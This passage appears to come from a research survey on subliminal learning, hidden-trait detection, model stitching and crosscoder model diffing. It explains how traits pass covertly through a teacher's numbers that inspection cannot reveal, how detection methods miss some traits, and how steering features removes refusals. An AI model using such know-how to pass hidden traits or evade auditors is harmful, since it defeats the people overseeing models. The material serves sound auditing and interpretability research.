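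In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
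|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these effects were statistically significant, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

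When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities cover every word, including the names of animals, so they reveal the preference almost directly. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained when a small Pythia model taught a larger one.

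They also found that the numbers contain a simpler signal than the original shuffling control suggested. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the effect, and OLMo students showed 5 to 36%. Any outsider could count the numbers and notice the unusual frequencies, but working out that they mean "owl" is harder, because that connection may exist only in the model that produced them.

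### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes that the trait passes through a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

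Steering a model towards a trait made numbers from a teacher with that trait easier to predict, but did so reliably only when the two were the same model. Steering OLMo along its own direction for a trait made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so training an OLMo student on those numbers would not push it in that direction. This could explain why other models miss the signal.

Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that the signal depends on accidental connections inside a model. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise should have weakened it if the signal came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

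However, they found a matching steering vector only in students whose teachers had been steered, not in those whose teachers had received an instruction. The two studies measured the teacher's direction differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe used activations from requests to describe the animal.

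The student often acquires something other than the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the student's probabilities for 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, training on the output of a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

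A student can also fail to pick up its teacher's attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. A student's new preference is therefore only a rough guide to its teacher's.

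### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Inspecting the numbers does not reveal the trait, so newer detection methods examine how training on them changes a model. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in a student's weights with the base model's directions for individual words. This *weight lens* identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) compares several students of one teacher. The teacher produces datasets for different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model. The useful skills should vary from task to task, while a hidden trait should change the weights in about the same way each time. The method therefore favours directions in which the weight changes have a high average and a low variance across the students.

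Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1, 5 and 9 along a direction for programming skill, and by 1.9, 2.2 and 1.9 along a direction for liking owls. The programming direction has the larger average change (5 against 2) but also a much larger variance (about 10.7 against 0.02). Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for programming and 100 for owls, so the owl direction stands out. Researchers can then exaggerate the change along that direction. In the experiments, this made models mention the hidden animal in answers about other subjects.

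The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody still has to check what that direction does. The method also misses traits whose traces are uneven across datasets. Egan and colleagues argue that such traits are less worrying because students don't reliably inherit them, but a trait that appears only in rare situations could still be dangerous.

Both methods need the base model. An auditor who has only the suspicious data and an unrelated model can't use them in this form, and would have to rely on transfer between different models, which is much weaker.

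### Choosing between a relative and an outsider

The best reader for finding something hidden may thus be a poor judge of whether it is acceptable. A related judge tends to favour the target's answers, and a reader that shares the target's mistakes is unlikely to detect them. Through subliminal learning, a judge that has the same base model as the target and has trained on its outputs may also have acquired the trait it is supposed to detect. This remains a conjecture, because the subliminal learning experiments mostly involved harmless preferences and did not test judges.

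As with panels of judges, a reader from another developer may still make the same mistakes. Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15% of models' explanations misled all five predictors. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

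A related reader's bias matters less if its claims can be tested on the target. For example, a developer can test the claim that parameter names caused an error by renaming the parameters and running the target again. A verdict that an answer is good or safe usually can't be tested this way, so an unrelated judge and some human labels are more useful for these verdicts than familiarity with the target. A related reader's approval also deserves less trust than its criticism, at least where the reader is known to be lenient.

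When the suspected problem came from fine-tuning, the model from before that fine-tuning may be the best reader, because it represents most things in nearly the same way as the target but hasn't learned the new trait. Bersia and Gaintseva's results with hidden words support this choice. But the original model will share any fault that predates the fine-tuning, and finding that fault still requires an unrelated model.

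## Moving and matching features between models

A probe or feature dictionary built on one model's activations usually fails on another's, because different models arrange their activations differently. To get around this, researchers either translate activations from one model to the other or learn one dictionary for both. A translation can make two models look more alike than they are, while a joint dictionary can assign a feature to only one model when both have it.

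### Translating between two models

In *model stitching*, researchers join the early layers of model A to the late layers of model B and fit a simple map between them. The map turns an activation h from A into

T(h) = hP + b,

where P is a matrix and b is a vector. B's remaining layers then continue from T(h).

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. (The judge experiments were by other teams.) They trained the maps in both directions at once, so that translated activations came close to the other model's own activations on the same text and translating an activation there and back changed it as little as possible. The maps were not trained to predict words, so the stitched models' predictions are an independent test. The table gives perplexities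 (lower is better), converted from the published losses.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 36.6 | 23.1 | 54.1 | 67.4 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 21.5 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 26.6 | 15.3 |

GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium performs about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five combinations perform worse than either of their component models alone. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals', but this overstates the result for Gemma, where stitching the smaller model into the larger one gives 2.5 times the larger model's perplexity.

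Yet translating the smaller Gemma's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. The translated activations still contained nearly everything the smaller model needed, but not in a form the larger model could use well.

### Reusing probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that work from activations, on the smaller Pythia model for eight yes-or-no tasks. They then translated the larger model's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied the probes to them. Without retraining, the probes were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. But a probe used this way can't detect anything the translation discards.

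Moving a steering vector takes only the matrix P, because a direction is a difference between two activations and the vector b cancels:

(hP + b) − (h′P + b) = (h − h′)P.

For the Gemma pair, the researchers built vectors that make a model answer in a language other than English. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations on that language and on English. They moved each vector to the other model and counted how many answers to 163 prompts were in the intended language. The moved vectors worked on average, but results varied by language. Some did about as well as the receiving model's own vector, and others did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. A failed transfer doesn't show that the receiving model lacks a concept, since its own vector for the same language can still work.

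Sparse autoencoder dictionaries needed more training. To use the smaller model's dictionary on the larger model, the researchers translated activations down, applied the dictionary and translated the result back up. In Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%, partly because the larger model's activations have more dimensions. A linear map from two dimensions to three can reach only a plane, and a dictionary moved up from a smaller model can likewise reach only part of the larger model's activation space.

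The moved dictionary was still a good starting point for training on the larger Pythia model. Starting from it took 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even including the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

To separate structural features from semantic ones, a language model was used to rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. An auditor who moves a dictionary to a larger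 model should therefore expect some semantic features to stop working.

### Stitching models that use different information

Researchers also use stitching to measure similarity. If B's late layers work well with A's activations, they often conclude that A and B represent similar information. For this purpose, they usually train the map on the final task, such as naming the object in a photograph.

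In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that this conclusion does not follow. They took a model that recognised grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and stitched into it a model that had learned only to tell ten plain colours apart. They trained and tested the map on patches of colour, and the combined model classified them with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. The images contained no digits, so the two models can't have been using the same information.

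The sender doesn't have to be a model. Smith and colleagues drew a random vector for each of ten classes and added noise to make thousands of examples. A digit classifier sorted these successfully when it received them through a trained map. An ImageNet classifier sorted similar noise with 97 to 100% accuracy when the noise entered at later layers, although it gets only 76% of real photographs right. At the two earliest entry points, accuracy was below 5%. In another test, the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted ten categories of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the whole classifier on birdsong.

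The algebra shows why this is easy. Suppose the colour model represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), while the digit model's activations are around (5, 1) for a zero and (2, 7) for a one. A matrix P with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7) turns red into a zero and green into a one:

(1, 0)P = (5, 1) and (0, 1)P = (2, 7).

The same works for ten classes if the sender's ten class centres are linearly independent. A task-trained stitch can therefore succeed whenever the sender's classes form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the random clusters noisier, so they overlapped more.

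Testing on new examples doesn't help here, although it does expose a map with too many adjustable coefficients. A new red patch lands in the same place as the old ones, so the map works just as well on it.

In perhaps the clearest demonstration, the researchers stitched a digit classifier to itself but trained the map on shifted labels, so that a zero counted as a one, a one as a two, and so on. The stitched model learned the shifted labels, especially when they joined it at later layers, even though the original model must represent zeros and ones differently to tell them apart.

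### Matching activations instead of answers

This objection applies less to the language-model maps above, because Chen and colleagues trained them to reproduce the other model's activations, not to get answers right. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two kinds of training on image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on the same collection of small photographs.

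Under any measure of similarity, a layer should be more similar to itself than to other layers of the same network. Maps trained to match activations always passed this test, but maps trained on the task passed for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in the transformer, although each had started from a map that matched activations.

Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations, and the detectors could usually distinguish a task-trained map's output from real activations. Task training had produced activations that the receiver would not normally have but that still led to the right answers. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that if even this flexible kind of matching fails, the failure can still be evidence that two models differ. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because the training may have missed a map that works.

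Matching activations is more reliable but far from perfect. When two networks were trained from different starting weights, a layer in one was most compatible with the corresponding layer in the other 66% of the time for ResNet-18 and 12% of the time for the transformer. The transformer's result is little better than the 8% expected from guessing among its twelve layers.

Stitching can also make models look alike when they use different information. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a model on photographs in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the category. They stitched this model into an ordinary one, using photographs that showed both the pixel and the object. Even when the map was trained to match activations, the models looked very similar in the late layers. Whenever the first model detected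 the pixel for "cat", the ordinary one detected a cat, so a map between the two was easy to fit.

Their remedy is to fit the map on synthetic images. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first model's activations nearly match those for a real photograph, such as one of a cat. If that model relies on the pixel, the new image may contain the right pixel and nothing that looks like a cat. The ordinary model's activations will then be quite different from those for a real cat, and a map fitted on such images won't work on real photographs. With this control, the similarity between the two models fell to chance in the later layers.

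The control is strict, because it also lowers the similarity between two ordinary models that differ only in their starting weights. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for how similar such models really are.

Another weakness of one-way maps is that a map from model A to model B may use parts of A's activations that have no effect on A's own behaviour, as Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search*. Grant instead looks for the parts that do affect behaviour in each model, swaps their contents between the models in both directions, and checks whether each model's answers change as expected.

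### The hypothesis of converging representations

Some researchers have explained successful stitching by the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks or kinds of data. Smith and colleagues reply that photographs, birdsong and random noise have no shared reality that could explain their results. This removes one piece of support for the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on comparing the geometry of models' activations.

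The June 2026 results from Athanasiadis and colleagues support limited convergence. Under their stricter control, networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images were consistently more alike than ordinary networks were. If convergence were general, ordinary networks with the same design and training data should also have been very similar. These tests cover only image classifiers. For language models, the stitching results above show that models of one family trained on the same data share features, which is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis.

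### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It processes both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature j a single strength f_j, but it learns a separate direction for that feature in each model. Leaving out constants, the activations of a base model and its chat version are approximately

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base) and h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j(chat).

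A feature whose direction in the base model has zero length contributes nothing to rebuilding that model's activations. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that most such features were present in the base model too, although earlier researchers had taken them to be concepts the model learned during chat training.

The problem comes from the penalty that keeps the features sparse. For each feature, the original crosscoder adds a cost proportional to

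f_j (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖).

This *L1 penalty* can hide a shared feature in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, it reduces the base direction to zero although the base model uses the concept. Suppose a concept adds 1.5 to the base model's activation and 2 to the chat model's, the feature's strength is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 3. With squared errors, training chooses lengths B and C to minimise

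(1.5 − B)² + (2 − C)² + 3(B + C).

The best values are B = 0 and C = 0.5. The feature now appears to exist only in the chat model, although the concept is three quarters as strong in the base model.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose a shared feature has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 3 in each model. Its sparsity penalty is 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. Two separate features have the same total penalty, 2 × (3 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 3) = 12, and rebuild the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared one. A researcher looking at the split dictionary would wrongly conclude that the chat model had gained one concept and lost another.

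### Testing for false differences

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues check whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β(base) that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j d_j(chat) − h_base‖²,

where the sum runs over many texts, and do the same for the chat model. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. In the shrinkage example it is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

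Researchers can also distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling by replacing the activations with either the crosscoder's reconstruction or its reconstruction error, which is the part it missed. In complete shrinkage, the concept is in the reconstruction error for the base model's activations. In latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because another feature supplies it.

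The remedy is to enforce sparsity differently, with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. It doesn't penalise the lengths of the features' directions, so nothing pushes a useful direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because they would take up two of the limited places instead of one.

The table shows how many features appeared to belong only to the fine-tuned model, based on the lengths of their two directions. A feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

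| Models compared | L1: features | L1: false | BatchTopK: features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

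Besides removing false differences, BatchTopK produced 301 features with ratios below 0.2 for the Gemma base and chat models, compared with 13 for the L1 version. Only 134 features passed the length test, so an auditor who relied on length alone would miss at least 167 of the 301.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model. Over the first few words of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 version, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered.

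Many of the chat-only features from BatchTopK had clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or various reasons for refusing a request. One feature was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" But over full responses, the parts of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap between the two models as all its features together.

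A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. In the L1 version, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features had almost the same direction, and about 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts. The two models apparently represented these concepts in the same way but used them in different contexts.

### Models with different architectures

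BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. It favours a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models, 1.2 in total, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so real differences between the models may be left out. In February 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addressed this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, with 5% exclusive partitions in the main experiments. In tests on artificial data with known differences, this recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones.

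The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. One of the features reserved for Llama was for American exceptionalism.

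A feature's reserved place doesn't prove that it is exclusive to one model, because the design forces its direction in the other model to be zero. Minder and colleagues' ratio can't be used directly either, because it applies the chat model's direction to the base model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models share a coordinate system. The researchers therefore fitted a separate linear map between the models and used it to translate each feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. The political features received the highest possible score for exclusivity.

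That score is weaker evidence than it seems. A translated direction may have no effect because the map failed, as with some of the language vectors above, even if the other model has the feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* is right to claim only that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's, since Llama may well still encode information about the Party's positions.

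As a further check, the researchers steered each model with the political features on 30 prompts. The Party feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama, and the American exceptionalism feature showed the reverse. They also trained the dictionary three times from different random starting points. The Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature twice, so researchers who train it only once can miss a difference between the models.

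Most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend using the method to list candidates and then testing each one. This can turn up differences that nobody was looking for, such as a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the refusals stopped, but the model mostly invented the requested text instead of reciting it. A developer can confirm this difference without a map between the models by asking both for the same song lyrics and comparing their answers.
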